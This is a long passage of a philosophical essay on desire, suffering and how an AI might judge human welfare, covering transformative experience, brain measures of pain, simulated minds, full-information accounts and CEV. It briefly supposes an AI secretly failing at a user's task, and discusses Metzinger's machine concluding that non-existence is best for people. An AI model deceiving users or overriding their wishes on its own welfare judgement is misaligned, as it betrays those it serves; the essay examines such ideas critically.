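Paul says an experience can transform someone in two ways. It can teach them something they could not have learned otherwise, as the first taste of durian (a strong-smelling fruit) does, and it can change what they care about. Having a child often does both. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should give each possible outcome a value, weight it by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul objects that someone who has never been a parent can't do this if the value of being a parent depends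 on what being one is like for them.

Losing all craving would probably be transformative in both ways. It is hard to imagine beforehand, and afterwards a person might no longer care about much of what matters to her now.

Several philosophers have replied that people can estimate how good an outcome would be without being able to imagine it. Elizabeth Harman argues that they can rely on the testimony of people who have been through it. Richard Pettigrew treats the value of the outcome as one more unknown, to which a person can assign probabilities on the basis of evidence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a woman values her present life at 6 out of 10. Of people like her who have lost their craving, 70 per cent value their new lives at 8, 20 per cent at 5 and 10 per cent at 2. The expected value of losing hers is

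0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.8

She can work this out without knowing how any of these lives would feel.

Paul has two main answers. First, the woman can't be sure which people are like her in the ways that matter, since what matters may be something nobody recorded. Second, if she makes such a personal decision from a table of other people's ratings and ignores her own sense of what her life would be like, she seems to give up authority over her own life.

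Finding similar people is a serious but familiar difficulty, and better records would reduce it. The worry about authority is much weaker when the AI only advises. People don't expect a surgeon to imagine having the patient's operation before recommending it, and most patients would rather she knew the success rate. The worry is still a reason for an AI to leave the decision to the woman.

The ratings also come from people the change has already altered, and better records would not fix that. Vampires may approve of being vampires because they now have vampires' tastes. Whether or not anyone could compare the two lives fairly, the AI should at least avoid treating the 6.8 as the judgment of the woman who is asking.

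### What an AI would need to know

Suppose an AI found that the old claim about desire was largely true: after getting what they wanted, people fell into a state they described as empty and restless, and they gave up time and money to escape it. The AI would then know what causes this state, how long it lasts and what people will sacrifice to avoid it, but it might still have no idea what the emptiness is like.

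For most purposes, knowledge of the first kind is enough to act well. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can treat one properly. Her patients tell her that it is worse than a broken arm, and she sees how urgently they want relief. Her lack of personal experience would do harm only if it led her to doubt them, or to overlook symptoms that someone who had had a kidney stone would have asked about. An AI could similarly overlook important details if it treated every state that people call bad as the same. Grief and boredom are both unpleasant, but a bored man may welcome a new project that a grieving one would find intolerable.

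The AI would depend most on human reports when comparing how bad different states are. For example, it might need to know whether a year of mild emptiness after success is worse than a month of intense longing before it. Only people who have experienced both can compare them directly, and their memories may mislead them, as the students' memories of the cold water did. Their choices also help, but interpreting them requires assuming something about how choices relate to feelings. There are no reports from infants, or of states that nobody has yet been in.

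Even if the AI had feelings of its own, it would still depend on evidence from people. Suppose its designers put it into a state that they believed was boredom. To find out whether that state resembled human boredom, the AI would have to compare the state's causes and effects, and its own description of the state, with what people say about their boredom. Until it did this, its experience could mislead it about people as easily as inform it.

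Whether a machine that had never suffered would care about suffering depends on its motives, which depend on how people build it. A torturer may know very well what pain is like, so that knowledge doesn't guarantee kindness.

### Reading pain from the brain

If researchers could measure feelings directly in the brain, an AI might need to rely less on what people say. They have come closest with pain. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues published four brain-scanning studies with 114 volunteers in all. They applied heat to people's arms, asked them to rate the pain, and found the pattern of brain activity that best predicted the ratings. When they tested the pattern on new people, it correctly identified 93 per cent of the painful cases and 93 per cent of the harmless ones. It also became weaker when volunteers received a strong opioid painkiller.

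In another of the four studies, people who had recently been through an unwanted breakup looked at pictures of their former partners. The pattern distinguished heat pain from this distress. It did so less accurately, except when two scans of the same person were compared. The pattern therefore measures one kind of physical pain and would miss most of the suffering that supposedly follows satisfied desires.

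The measure's authority also comes from reports, because Wager and colleagues chose the pattern for its ability to predict what volunteers said. If the volunteers had all misdescribed their pain in the same way, the computer would have learned to predict the misdescription. In a study published in 2016, Tim Salomons and colleagues scanned two people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. The brain regions that scientists often call the "pain matrix" responded to painful stimuli much as they do in other people, though this was a cruder measure than Wager's pattern. The researchers concluded that activity in these regions is not specific to pain, rather than that the two people were in pain without knowing it.

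Once researchers have calibrated a measure against people's reports, it can add information that the reports don't contain. In 2018, Matthias Zunhammer, Ulrike Bingel and Wager pooled 20 studies of placebos, with about 600 participants. Placebos lowered people's pain ratings by 0.66 standard deviations, but Wager's pattern by only 0.08. Some participants may have reported less pain to be polite to the experimenter. Or the pattern may mainly reflect signals arriving from the body, while a placebo changes how much those signals bother people. The scans can't show which explanation is right, but they show that a placebo works differently from an opioid.

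The same method can help test claims about meditation. In 2024, Gabriel Riegner, Fadel Zeidan and colleagues reported that mindfulness meditation during painful heat reduced both pain ratings and Wager's pattern, and reduced the pattern more than a placebo cream did. This counts against the suspicion that meditators who report less suffering have merely learned to stop complaining, though only for brief pain in a laboratory.

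In 2023, Leonie Koban, Wager and Hedy Kober published a comparable measure for craving, a brain pattern that predicts how strongly people say they crave the food or drugs in a picture. Researchers could use it to check whether meditators' craving falls before their distress does, and the result would be harder to fake than answers to two questionnaires. But researchers couldn't tell from the pattern whether craving itself hurts, because Koban and colleagues fitted it to ratings of craving, not suffering.

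Comparing one person's pain with another's is still difficult. In later tests, the pain pattern tracked changes in one person's pain much better than it predicted who reported the most pain. An AI deciding which of two people needed help more urgently would still have to ask them.

### When the model is a person

An AI could also build a detailed model of a particular woman, give the modelled woman everything she wants, and see what happens to her. It could then run the model again from the same starting point without granting her wishes. No experiment on a real person can make this comparison, because she can't live through the same period both with and without her wishes granted.

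The modelled woman might really suffer. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that a sufficiently faithful computer copy of a human brain would be conscious, though philosophers who think consciousness requires a biological brain reject this. They also suggest that running a computation faster does not reduce the amount of experience in it. To learn how a treatment affects a marriage after fifty years, an AI might run the simulation in an afternoon, but the simulated couple would have lived through all fifty years. Running the simulation again would double any misery they experienced.

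An AI that simulated people could inspect every simulated brain cell, but it would still have to rely on what those people said and did to find out which patterns of activity were unpleasant. Simulation would give it more reports, and unusually complete information about what was happening when people made them, but the AI would not learn from it what their feelings were like.

Yudkowsky, who raised this problem in 2004, pointed out that he can imagine other people, at least roughly, without creating new people in his head. He also thought perfect prediction was impossible, because random quantum events would make a copy of someone gradually diverge from the original. He concluded that the AI should predict abstract properties of the outcome, such as whether most people would come to reject some practice, rather than every detail of their lives. Even if a ban on sentient simulations made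 its predictions about individuals less accurate, he hoped the AI could still provide what he called "emergency first aid".

Simple arithmetic supports this hope. Suppose a crude model gives each of 10,000 people an 80 per cent chance of wanting to be rid of craving if they knew more. Any one person's answer remains uncertain. But if these chances are correct and the people's answers are independent, there is about a 95 per cent chance that between 79.2 and 80.8 per cent of them would want to be rid of it.

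This works only for errors that differ from person to person and so cancel out, but the biases that Yudkowsky feared from such a ban are systematic. Suppose the designers leave out whatever makes long boredom unbearable, since including it might make the model itself bored. The model would underestimate how much everybody wants to escape boredom, and including all eight billion people would not correct the error. Such a bias would probably be worst for the most intense feelings, which matter most to the claim that satisfied desires lead to suffering.

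Yudkowsky worried in particular about a bias in deciding which simulations count as sentient. The AI needs an answer before it can simulate anyone safely. But if it looks for one by working out what people would conclude after long thought, it may have to model, in great detail, people reflecting on their own consciousness, and those models seem the most likely to be conscious. He also conceded that a ban might prevent the extrapolation from starting at all, and told readers to ask him again in a year.

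Yudkowsky was more critical of this kind of solution in *Nonperson Predicates*. He asked how anyone could know that a model containing abstractions would predict what people say about consciousness without being conscious. A part the programmer has labelled "abstract" still contributes to the computation, and the whole may be sentient. He proposed looking for a one-sided test that would identify some programs as definitely not people and leave the rest undecided. Such a test would not require a full theory of consciousness. A table of average life satisfaction by age and income would surely pass, but a model that could predict how a particular woman would feel in a life nobody has led might be too much like a person to pass.

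In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computer "mind crime". He imagines an AI creating trillions of conscious simulations to improve its understanding of human psychology, exposing them to various stimuli, and destroying them once they yield no new information, as scientists do with laboratory rats. The victims could outnumber those of any genocide in history. He allows that creating sentient simulations may not always be wrong, since much depends on how good their lives are. But he thinks the danger is easy to overlook, because people normally assume that what happens inside a computer matters only through its effects outside.

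Bostrom's partial answer is that an AI could begin to follow CEV before it had finished working out what CEV is. We can already guess that people's idealised wishes would favour a future of rich and happy lives over one in which everyone sits in pain on a stool in a dark room. An AI could make similar guesses from the start. If it estimated that people would condemn simulations full of suffering, it would not run large numbers of them unnecessarily.

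This would prevent gratuitous cruelty, but it leaves open how much suffering the AI might consider necessary. It could decide that creating ten thousand miserable simulated lives was justified to avoid a mistake that would affect eight billion real ones. Under the Nuremberg Code, researchers may not reason this way about human subjects, who have to consent first. Nobody can ask a simulated person for consent before creating her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that limited harms to simulated characters in entertainment might be justified if it would be permissible to treat humans in the same way. If research had to meet the same standard, any experiment too cruel to do to real people would also be too cruel to do to simulated people who could feel it.

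The AI could not promise to simulate only happy lives, because if it is testing whether satisfied desires lead to suffering, it doesn't yet know which lives will be happy. It could stop each simulation at the first sign of serious distress, but then it would not learn whether the distress would have passed.

The problem remains even if we are unsure whether a model can feel anything. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom compares this to the position of two exterminators who have sealed a building and hear what may be somebody knocking inside. They would be reckless to release the gas just because the noise might be the wind. He recommends looking for precautions that take little effort. An AI could, for example, start with the crudest model that might answer its question, and ask living volunteers about anything they could safely try.

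## Would a better-informed self judge its own welfare correctly?

Under CEV, an AI that has learned how various lives feel to the people living them would act on what people would want if they had this knowledge, rather than directly on the knowledge. This extra step makes sense only if people judge their own welfare well once they have the facts.

An actress, Ruth, longs to be famous but would be miserable if she were. Strangers would interrupt her dinners, and she would begin to doubt her friends' motives for calling. Many philosophers hold a full-information account of welfare, on which what is good for Ruth is what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of this view to two intuitions. One is that nothing can be good for Ruth unless it connects with something that motivates her, or could. The other is that her motives would be better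 if she knew the facts.

### From Mill's judges to Railton's adviser

John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes how later philosophers built on this test. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered a version in which a person's good is what she herself would desire if she had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of how it would turn out. Ruth's forecast is wrong mainly on the emotional side. She may know that strangers approach famous people in restaurants, but she can't imagine how she will feel the four-hundredth time it happens to her.

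In 1979 Richard Brandt turned the forecast into a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and when they bear on her desire. Nobody praises, scolds or rewards her while she does this, so that any change comes from the facts alone. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this procedure. Ruth would picture the ruined dinners whenever she longed for fame, and the longing would presumably fade.

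However, learning facts can remove a desire without showing that it was mistaken. Allan Gibbard objected that a vivid awareness of what goes on inside people's bodies might put him off eating in company, though it is sensible to want company at dinner.

Informed people also have different needs from uninformed ones. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, give the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up when it starts. A fully informed version of her already knows, so she doesn't want to look it up. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what her informed self would want her actual self to want, given her actual situation.

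In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Similarly, Ruth's adviser might want her to prefer stage work in a town where nobody recognises actors. The adviser might even want her to keep dreaming of fame for another year, if the dream gets her to auditions.

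Railton's version also answers a complaint in the LessWrong post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The post points out that people who already know a film don't want to watch it, and warns that extrapolation could remove most of our desires in the same way. A reader replied that he might well recommend a film to someone else without wanting to see it again himself.

### Can one mind compare every life?

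The adviser has to know what fame, a quiet life and every other option would be like for Ruth. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. He assumed that some lives can be judged only by living them, a view close to Paul's later one about transformative experience. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the argument, which considers two ways one mind could live several lives.

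In the serial version, the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, so each life changes how the next one feels. In Sobel's example, an adviser who has already experienced many of Ruth's possible first kisses can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone.

The order in which the adviser experiences the two lives can even reverse which one the adviser prefers. Suppose the adviser lives quietly first and rates that life 7, then finds fame exhausting by comparison and rates it 5. An adviser who starts with fame might rate it 7, then find the quiet life dull and rate it 5. Each prefers the life that came first, and neither order seems more correct.

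In the amnesia version, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This keeps each life fresh while it lasts, but the adviser finally compares them with a mind that holds memories of fame, prison and a convent alongside Ruth's quiet life, and remembering her life that way may be very unlike living it. Sobel added that the sudden return of so many lives might drive the adviser mad. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that requiring the adviser to stay sane may not help, because a mind that could do so might be too unlike Ruth's to speak for her.

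Rosati (1995) describes full-information accounts as promising a bird's-eye view of all a person's possible lives. She doubts that anyone could have such a view and still be someone in particular. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) explains the point by contrasting lives with ice cream. Choosing liquorice over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing a life of sympathetic attention over one of determined obtuseness does. An ordinary person has to be a certain sort of person already to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality with which to prefer one. Murphy (1999) quotes a related point from Sobel, that the limitations idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

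Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also suggests telling Ruth everything she is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. Gwern discusses theses by Anton Tupa and Stephen Campbell. Tupa denies that an adviser must take up the viewpoint of a life to assess it. Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Gwern thinks the whole argument depends on requiring an infallible adviser. Without this requirement, an adviser may sometimes contradict itself or lack some information and still be useful.

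A muddled adviser is a bigger problem for a philosopher defining Ruth's good than for an engineer building an AI to help her. If Ruth's good simply is whatever her adviser wants for her, the adviser can't be mistaken about it, so a muddled adviser makes Ruth's good itself muddled. An AI that only aims to help Ruth can manage with a rough comparison of a few lives. If fame makes nearly everyone like her wretched, even a poor adviser will notice. The difficulty is most serious for changes that would alter Ruth's own standards of comparison, such as losing all craving.

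### An adviser with a low opinion of Ruth's life

Sobel also objects that the adviser might decide Ruth would be better off dead. After experiencing something close to perfection, the adviser might see her ordinary life as we would see the prospect of living with a severe brain injury. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that this verdict would reflect how far her life falls short of the adviser's, not necessarily how good it is.

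Yudkowsky answered this in a comment on the article. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. To use invented numbers, suppose the adviser's life is worth 100, Ruth's is worth 10, and a life below 0 is not worth living. If the adviser counts losses double, dropping to Ruth's level is a loss of 90 that feels like −180, even though a life at 10 is worth living. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would have to convert judgements about gains and losses into judgements about outcomes anyway, since people who judge by gains and losses end up with circular preferences. He would also give the adviser an accurate model of how the real Ruth reacts, so it could see that a modest improvement would delight her. Another reader thought the obvious advice would be to raise Ruth to the adviser's level.

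The conversion seems right, but it assumes that somebody knows where zero is. If Ruth's life is worth 10, the adviser is exaggerating, but if it is worth −10, the adviser has noticed something terrible. The claim that satisfied desires lead to suffering is partly a claim about where ordinary lives fall on this scale, so designers who assume that ordinary lives are above zero have already rejected its most pessimistic versions.

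An adviser can also become too sympathetic to a life. Yudkowsky writes that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think it a splendid idea. An adviser who felt that pull at full strength might recommend it. He would rather judge possible future experiences by his current values than let the urges of each future self carry over into the judgment. This rules out heroin, but it also means that Ruth would use her present tastes to judge a life that would give her different ones. Yudkowsky admits that he has moved Sobel's problem rather than solved it, since somebody still has to specify how much, and in what way, a person cares about the selves she might become.

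Ruth might also have no reason to care what her adviser wants. Rosati argues that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and that full information could break this connection. Norlin gives the case of a woman who upsets her friends by pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, but the woman herself may lack it and so may not care what the adviser wants. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information accounts against the related charge that they ignore people's ideals about what sort of person to be. He counts those ideals among a person's existing motives. An empathetic adviser would therefore want something the tactless woman already wants if she would like to be kinder, but Rosati's objection still applies if she wouldn't.

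### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should prefer informed desires to actual ones. We change a watch's battery so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, improving Ruth's desires makes sense if they detect what is good for her. If her desires are what makes things good for her, Enoch could see no reason to improve them, except that philosophers dislike what her actual desires imply is good for her.

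Sobel replies that the fact to get right is what the options are like, not a fact about their value. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best will have her rinse her mouth between flavours, so that she tastes each one as it is. The tester needs no opinion about which flavour ought to win. Likewise, Ruth desires fame as she imagines it, which doesn't exist. Her desire is really for fame only if it would survive an accurate picture of fame. On this view, the subjectivist idealises to find out what Ruth wants, not to improve on it.

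Sobel's reply is convincing in the cases of Ruth and ice cream. It justifies correcting Ruth's understanding of her options, but not making her cleverer, calmer, kinder or more self-controlled. CEV makes several of these changes, which need a separate justification.

The dispute also affects what it means for an informed self to judge "correctly". Muehlhauser and Williamson treat the extrapolation of one person as a way for an AI to find out, well enough, what is of value to her. CEV would then resemble Enoch's watch, in that it could be wrong about Ruth and the AI could compare it with other instruments, such as how she feels. But Arbital identifies what is right with the speaker's extrapolated volition, and if a person's good is defined in the same way, a perfectly informed self cannot be wrong about it. Her judgement could still conflict with how she feels, and a hedonist would then say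 she had misjudged her welfare.

### A parliament of possible selves

CEV needs some idea of what each person would want before it can look for agreement between people, so it inherits many of these problems. Muehlhauser and Williamson add another problem from Sobel. Ruth at thirty and Ruth at sixty would have different informed selves, whose advice may conflict, and choosing between them seems arbitrary.

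They suggest borrowing an idea from Bostrom. The AI models many versions of Ruth, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. Some of them get seats in an imaginary parliament, where they vote and make trades. The AI can then combine their views without any version having to live several lives or lose its memory. But no member has lived every life, so members may overrate or underrate their own. If most of Ruth's possible lives would drive her mad, a parliament chosen at random would be mostly mad. Readers of the article worried that members might prolong the debate to keep themselves in existence, or push Ruth to become like them. The better-off-dead objection also still applies.

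The rules for bargaining matter too. According to Arbital, Bostrom's original proposal assumes that if the members can't agree, one of them, picked at random, decides everything. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives great power to a malicious minority. Arbital describes the problem for a parliament of different people, but it could arise within one person. Suppose that 99 versions of Ruth would each arrange a life they all value at 1, while one has come to hate her and would arrange a life they value at −100. To each of the 99, a random choice is worth

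0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would therefore do better to accept a life worth nothing than to let the negotiations fail. The hateful version could ruin Ruth's life with one vote in a hundred. Arbital now treats this as enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random choice.

### Cravings that survive the facts

Ruth's mistake is the easiest kind to correct because her desire depends on a false belief about what fame would do to her. Other desires persist even after the false belief is corrected.

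Burton discusses a Buddhist puzzle about this. If people crave things because they don't understand that nothing lasts, understanding it should end the craving. But Burton knows that the woman he loves will grow old and die, and he clings to her anyway. He considers several explanations of what his knowledge might lack.

He can reflect on the impermanence of a doughnut in a bakery and crave it at the same time, so his craving doesn't seem to come from thinking about impermanence too rarely. An unconscious belief that things last could explain the craving, but the main evidence for that belief is the craving itself, and he thinks we might as well blame undetectable demons. He might also crave things because he knows about impermanence only in theory, as newspaper readers know about floods in Bangladesh. But ordinary people see things change and watch people they love die, and they still cling.

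Some Buddhist schools hold that he has missed a more radical truth, that everyday objects are constructions of the mind. Burton answers that people can keep wanting what they know to be a fantasy. He also points out that this doctrine may be false, in which case anyone who stopped craving because they believed it would have been freed by ignorance. An AI whose only goal was to reduce craving might therefore find a comforting falsehood more effective than the truth.

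The remaining possibility is that he hasn't grasped that he ought to stop craving. Burton doubts that it's obvious he ought to, because the joys of attachment may outweigh the grief. Even if he ought to, he could know it and still crave, just as plenty of smokers know they ought not to smoke. Burton concludes that the puzzle is mostly only apparent, since many Buddhists never thought that knowledge was enough. Knowledge gives people a reason to give up craving, but giving it up takes long practice in changing how they think, speak and act.

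This is awkward for Brandt, whose cognitive psychotherapy consists of thinking about the facts often and vividly. If a craving can survive that treatment, as the doughnut example suggests, Brandt has to call it rational, even in an addict who hates it. Railton's adviser handles this case better, because an informed addict may still crave the drug and yet want his actual self to be free of the craving, much as a man who can't stop smoking may be glad that his son never started.

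CEV can also give the modelled person more self-control, but then the improvement comes from the self-control, not the information. And not every desire that persists once a person knows the facts is a mistake. If Burton understands exactly how much his wife's death would hurt and still thinks that loving her possessively is worth it, there is no error for extrapolation to correct.

### Standards formed by deprivation

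People who have had very little may judge their lives by the low standards they are used to. The economist Amartya Sen often cited a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with about one widow in forty. Sen thought the widows' health was worse, if anything, and that they had learned to expect so little that they didn't complain. Philosophers call preferences "adaptive" when they have shrunk to fit people's circumstances.

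Information would correct part of this. A doctor could tell a widow that she is anaemic and describe how much stronger she could feel. But if she believes that a widow should not want more for herself, she may accept the diagnosis and still ask for nothing, because her informed self would still judge her welfare by that belief.

Deprivation can also make people want too much. Brandt thought that a child starved of affection or money might grow into an adult who wants it excessively, and that cognitive psychotherapy would weaken this desire. Whether it usually would is an empirical question, and Burton's doughnut example gives a reason to doubt it.

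One might instead extrapolate the widow as she would have been with a better childhood. CEV's clause about having "grown up farther together" could permit something like this. But that woman would have different loves and loyalties as well as higher expectations, and the real widow might not recognise her as a version of herself.

Outsiders also misjudge who has lowered their standards. Many disabled people say their lives are good and resent being told they have merely got used to bad ones. Someone who has given up craving might likewise be living well or merely used to a bad life. A survey might not distinguish a contented monk from a resigned widow, since both want little and rarely complain. It would help to know whether the monk had other options, whether he knew what they were like, and whether people who leave the monastery are glad they did. An AI can collect this evidence, but it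 must still decide how much weight to give a person's satisfaction when that person never had a choice.

### Reflection without new evidence

The informed Ruth rejects fame because somebody has told her that it would make her miserable. If the AI's records wrongly showed that fame makes people like her happier, the informed Ruth would want fame even more than the real Ruth does. Extrapolation turns beliefs about causes into wishes without checking those beliefs, so it can correct a mistake about what makes people happy only if it starts with evidence.

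Ruth can make some progress without new evidence. With more time to think, she might notice that two of her plans conflict, or remember that she hated being recognised after a television advertisement. Extrapolation would have improved her judgement in either case, but the memory is evidence from her own experience.

More thought doesn't always help people choose what they will like. In an experiment published in 1993, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues let students pick a poster to take home. Students who first had to write down why they liked or disliked each one were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. Wilson suggested that people give the reasons that are easy to put into words, and then choose based on those. This counts against assuming that a version of Ruth who has thought for longer must know better what will please her. But the experiment was small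 and concerned only posters, so it hardly shows that reflection is bad for people in general.

Some critics of CEV think this problem becomes worse when the thinking takes place in a simulation. Suppose the AI predicts what Ruth would want after fifty more years of life by simulating a world for her to live in. If its designers are convinced that fame makes people happy, and adjust the simulation until it matches that belief, the simulated Ruth will become famous and enjoy it. She will become certain that fame is good for her, but she will have learned only what the designers already believed. Spending five hundred years in the same world would make her more certain without correcting any mistake in that belief.

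This would also be hard to notice. Arbital aims to avoid tempting the programmers to impose their own values, and concedes that checking the results could bring the temptation back. But if nobody checks, a strange conclusion from a broken model will be accepted as easily as one that looks strange because the extrapolated person is wise.

The criticism applies mainly to extrapolation that relies on long reflection or simulated experience. It is weaker when the AI only gives its model of Ruth well-tested facts. Nothing in CEV prevents the AI from continuing to observe real people and correcting its model. The AI would then learn about fame from actresses, and would learn from the modelled Ruth only how she responds to what they report.

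### Which informed self?

Like the man whose pizza preferences run in a circle, Ruth may want different things depending on the order in which she learns the facts. Suppose one version of her reads the memoir of a star who loved being famous and then the statistics about lonely celebrities, while another version reads the statistics first. Both end up with the same information, but the first may remember the star as proof that fame can go well, and the second may remember her as a lucky exception. The order in which Ruth is made more intelligent and more patient could also change what she ends up wanting.

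The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2021 essay that there is no neutral way to resolve differences like these. There are many ways to idealise a person, they may lead to different values, and on a subjectivist view there are no independent facts about value to show which is right. One could ask which method an idealised Ruth would choose, but answering that requires already having chosen a method of idealising her. Carlsmith also worried that the approach makes people too passive, because it encourages them to expect a wiser self to tell them their values when they may have to decide for themselves what to stand for.

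Arbital says that if extrapolated wishes hardly ever agree, the designers have probably picked a silly way of extrapolating and should think again. This is reasonable up to a point, but the entry also warns against trying a dozen definitions until one looks acceptable, because that one would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

Letting the real Ruth choose the method would at least respect her authority over her own life. But if she wants fame badly enough, she may pick whichever method produces advice to pursue it. She could prevent this by choosing before she learns what advice each method produces, but she would then be relying on her present ideas about what makes a person wise.

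In many cases the choice of method won't matter. Muehlhauser and Williamson mention a man who is about to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water, and every sensible idealisation of him would put the glass down. Ruth's case may be nearly as clear if fame would make her miserable enough. Different methods are more likely to give different answers about craving. One informed version of Burton might conclude that possessive love isn't worth the grief and spend years training himself out of it, while another who knows just as much about grief might decide to go on loving as he does now. Further research on grief would not show the AI which version to follow.

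## What should follow if the findings contradict what people say they want?

Suppose an AI established that getting what one wants leads to suffering, contrary to most present evidence. Nora, a mathematician who has worked on one theorem for nine years, asks it to help her find the proof. It predicts that she will be elated for a month and then feel empty and restless for two years.

That doesn't mean the AI should refuse to help, because Nora may suffer even more if she keeps wanting the proof and never finds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding it would leave her 4 units of wellbeing worse off than losing interest in the theorem today. If a fruitless search would leave her 6 units worse off, the AI's help would spare her some suffering, unless she can stop wanting the proof. If a fruitless search would leave her only 2 units worse off, she would suffer less if nobody helped.

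It also matters which desires cause the harm. If only craving does, Nora can keep working on her theorem and learn to want it less desperately, perhaps through meditation or some future drug. If every desire does, giving up the theorem hardly helps, because she will still want food, friends and another theorem. Berridge's starving rats suggest that the AI couldn't safely remove all her desires either. It might do better to change her circumstances, for example by finding collaborators and a new problem for her before she finishes the old one, to shorten the empty period.

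What the AI should do also depends on what Nora cares about once she knows all this. If she cares most about not suffering, she may drop the theorem or ask for help with her craving. But she may decide that a proof she has wanted since she was a student is worth two bad years. An AI that acts on informed wishes should then help her, even though it expects her to suffer. If older colleagues have already warned her and she has made up her mind, it need not intervene.

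An AI following CEV could skip the conversation and act on its own prediction of her answer. If it predicted that she would give up the theorem, it might deliberately fail to find the proof without telling her. Telling her about the two empty years would test the prediction. If she still wants the proof, the AI learns, before doing anything she would object to, that it may have misjudged her.

### Metzinger's compassionate machine

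In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines an extreme case, in which a superintelligence is better than people at ethics as well as science and fully respects their interests. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer far more often than they can notice, and that their lives almost never contain as much good as bad. It also infers from people's behaviour that they implicitly value reducing suffering above increasing happiness. It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

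Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence, or at least being born human, is bad. Its supporters generally want people to stop having children, not to kill anyone. Metzinger wants to show that a rational and kind machine could conceivably adopt this view, not to predict that one will. It could do so just by trying to make people's own values consistent, without access to mysterious moral facts.

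Metzinger grants that the empirical premise, about how much creatures suffer, might be false. Survey answers count against it. The Swedish lottery players, for instance, were fairly satisfied with their lives on average. Metzinger's machine would discount such answers because it believes that evolution has built self-deception into every nervous system. That is possible, but a machine that ignores people's reports needs other evidence of how they feel, and brain measures are themselves validated against reports. An investigator could partly avoid this problem by asking people at random moments whether they would rather have slept through the past hour, since fear of death should have little influence on the answer. If people wished away most of their waking hours, the premise would look much stronger.

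The ethical premise is that preventing suffering takes priority over creating happiness. If a life contains happiness H and suffering S, measured on the same scale, and suffering counts w times as much as happiness, the life is worth starting when

H − wS > 0

Suppose a life contains 60 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and each unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness. The total is +20 if w is 2 and −20 if w is 4. Observation might supply the 60 and the 20, but choosing w is a value judgement. If suffering has absolute priority, a single toothache is enough to make a life's total negative, and the gloomy claim about most lives becomes unnecessary. Metzinger leaves open whether his machine would give suffering absolute or only relative priority.

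Metzinger supports the premise with the common intuition that helping a suffering person is more urgent than making a happy person happier. This is a reason to help the suffering person first, but someone who accepts it can still think that a mostly joyful life is worth starting. His machine also reasons that nobody can suffer from their own non-existence. This is true, but nobody can enjoy it either, so it is strange to say that non-existence is in anyone's interest. A defender could say instead that a world without miserable lives is better, even if it is better for nobody in particular.

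Metzinger expects nearly everyone to reject the machine's conclusion because of what he calls "existence bias". People will do almost anything to stay alive, he claims, even when it is not in their interest. He links this to what the Buddha called the craving for existence. Evolution would have given people this drive whether or not their lives were good, so wanting to live is weak evidence that life is worth living. But an evolutionary origin doesn't make a desire mistaken. Parents' love for their children has a similar origin, and few parents would want an AI to correct it. To show that the drive is a bias, the machine would need to show that people would reject it if they understood it. The drive also concerns staying alive, while anti-natalism concerns creating new people, so someone can want very much to live and still decide not to have children.

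In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor finds existence bias plausible, but objects that Metzinger doesn't specify how the machine learned what "ethics" means. If it inferred people's values only from their choices, it could never conclude that they were biased. If it extrapolated their values, it could resolve inconsistencies among those values in many ways. It could reach the anti-natalist conclusion despite people's vehement disagreement only if its designers had chosen a method that allowed this. The designers could allow it, because people may have serious blind spots, or rule it out beforehand and treat the wish to exist as beyond correction. Gloor also thinks that a view concerned only with experiences leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning.

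Someone who accepts Metzinger's premises still has other options. In *Suffering* (2017), he derives six logically possible ways to minimise suffering. The essay on the machine includes a milder story, "Scenario 2", in which the AI helps people change their brains until their lives are good on balance, though Metzinger points out that wild animals would go on suffering. Gloor prefers this scenario because far more people could support it. He would let rock climbers keep their moments of fear and aching muscles if they wanted them, because small amounts of suffering matter little compared with the disasters that might happen instead.

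### Would people give up reality to feel better?

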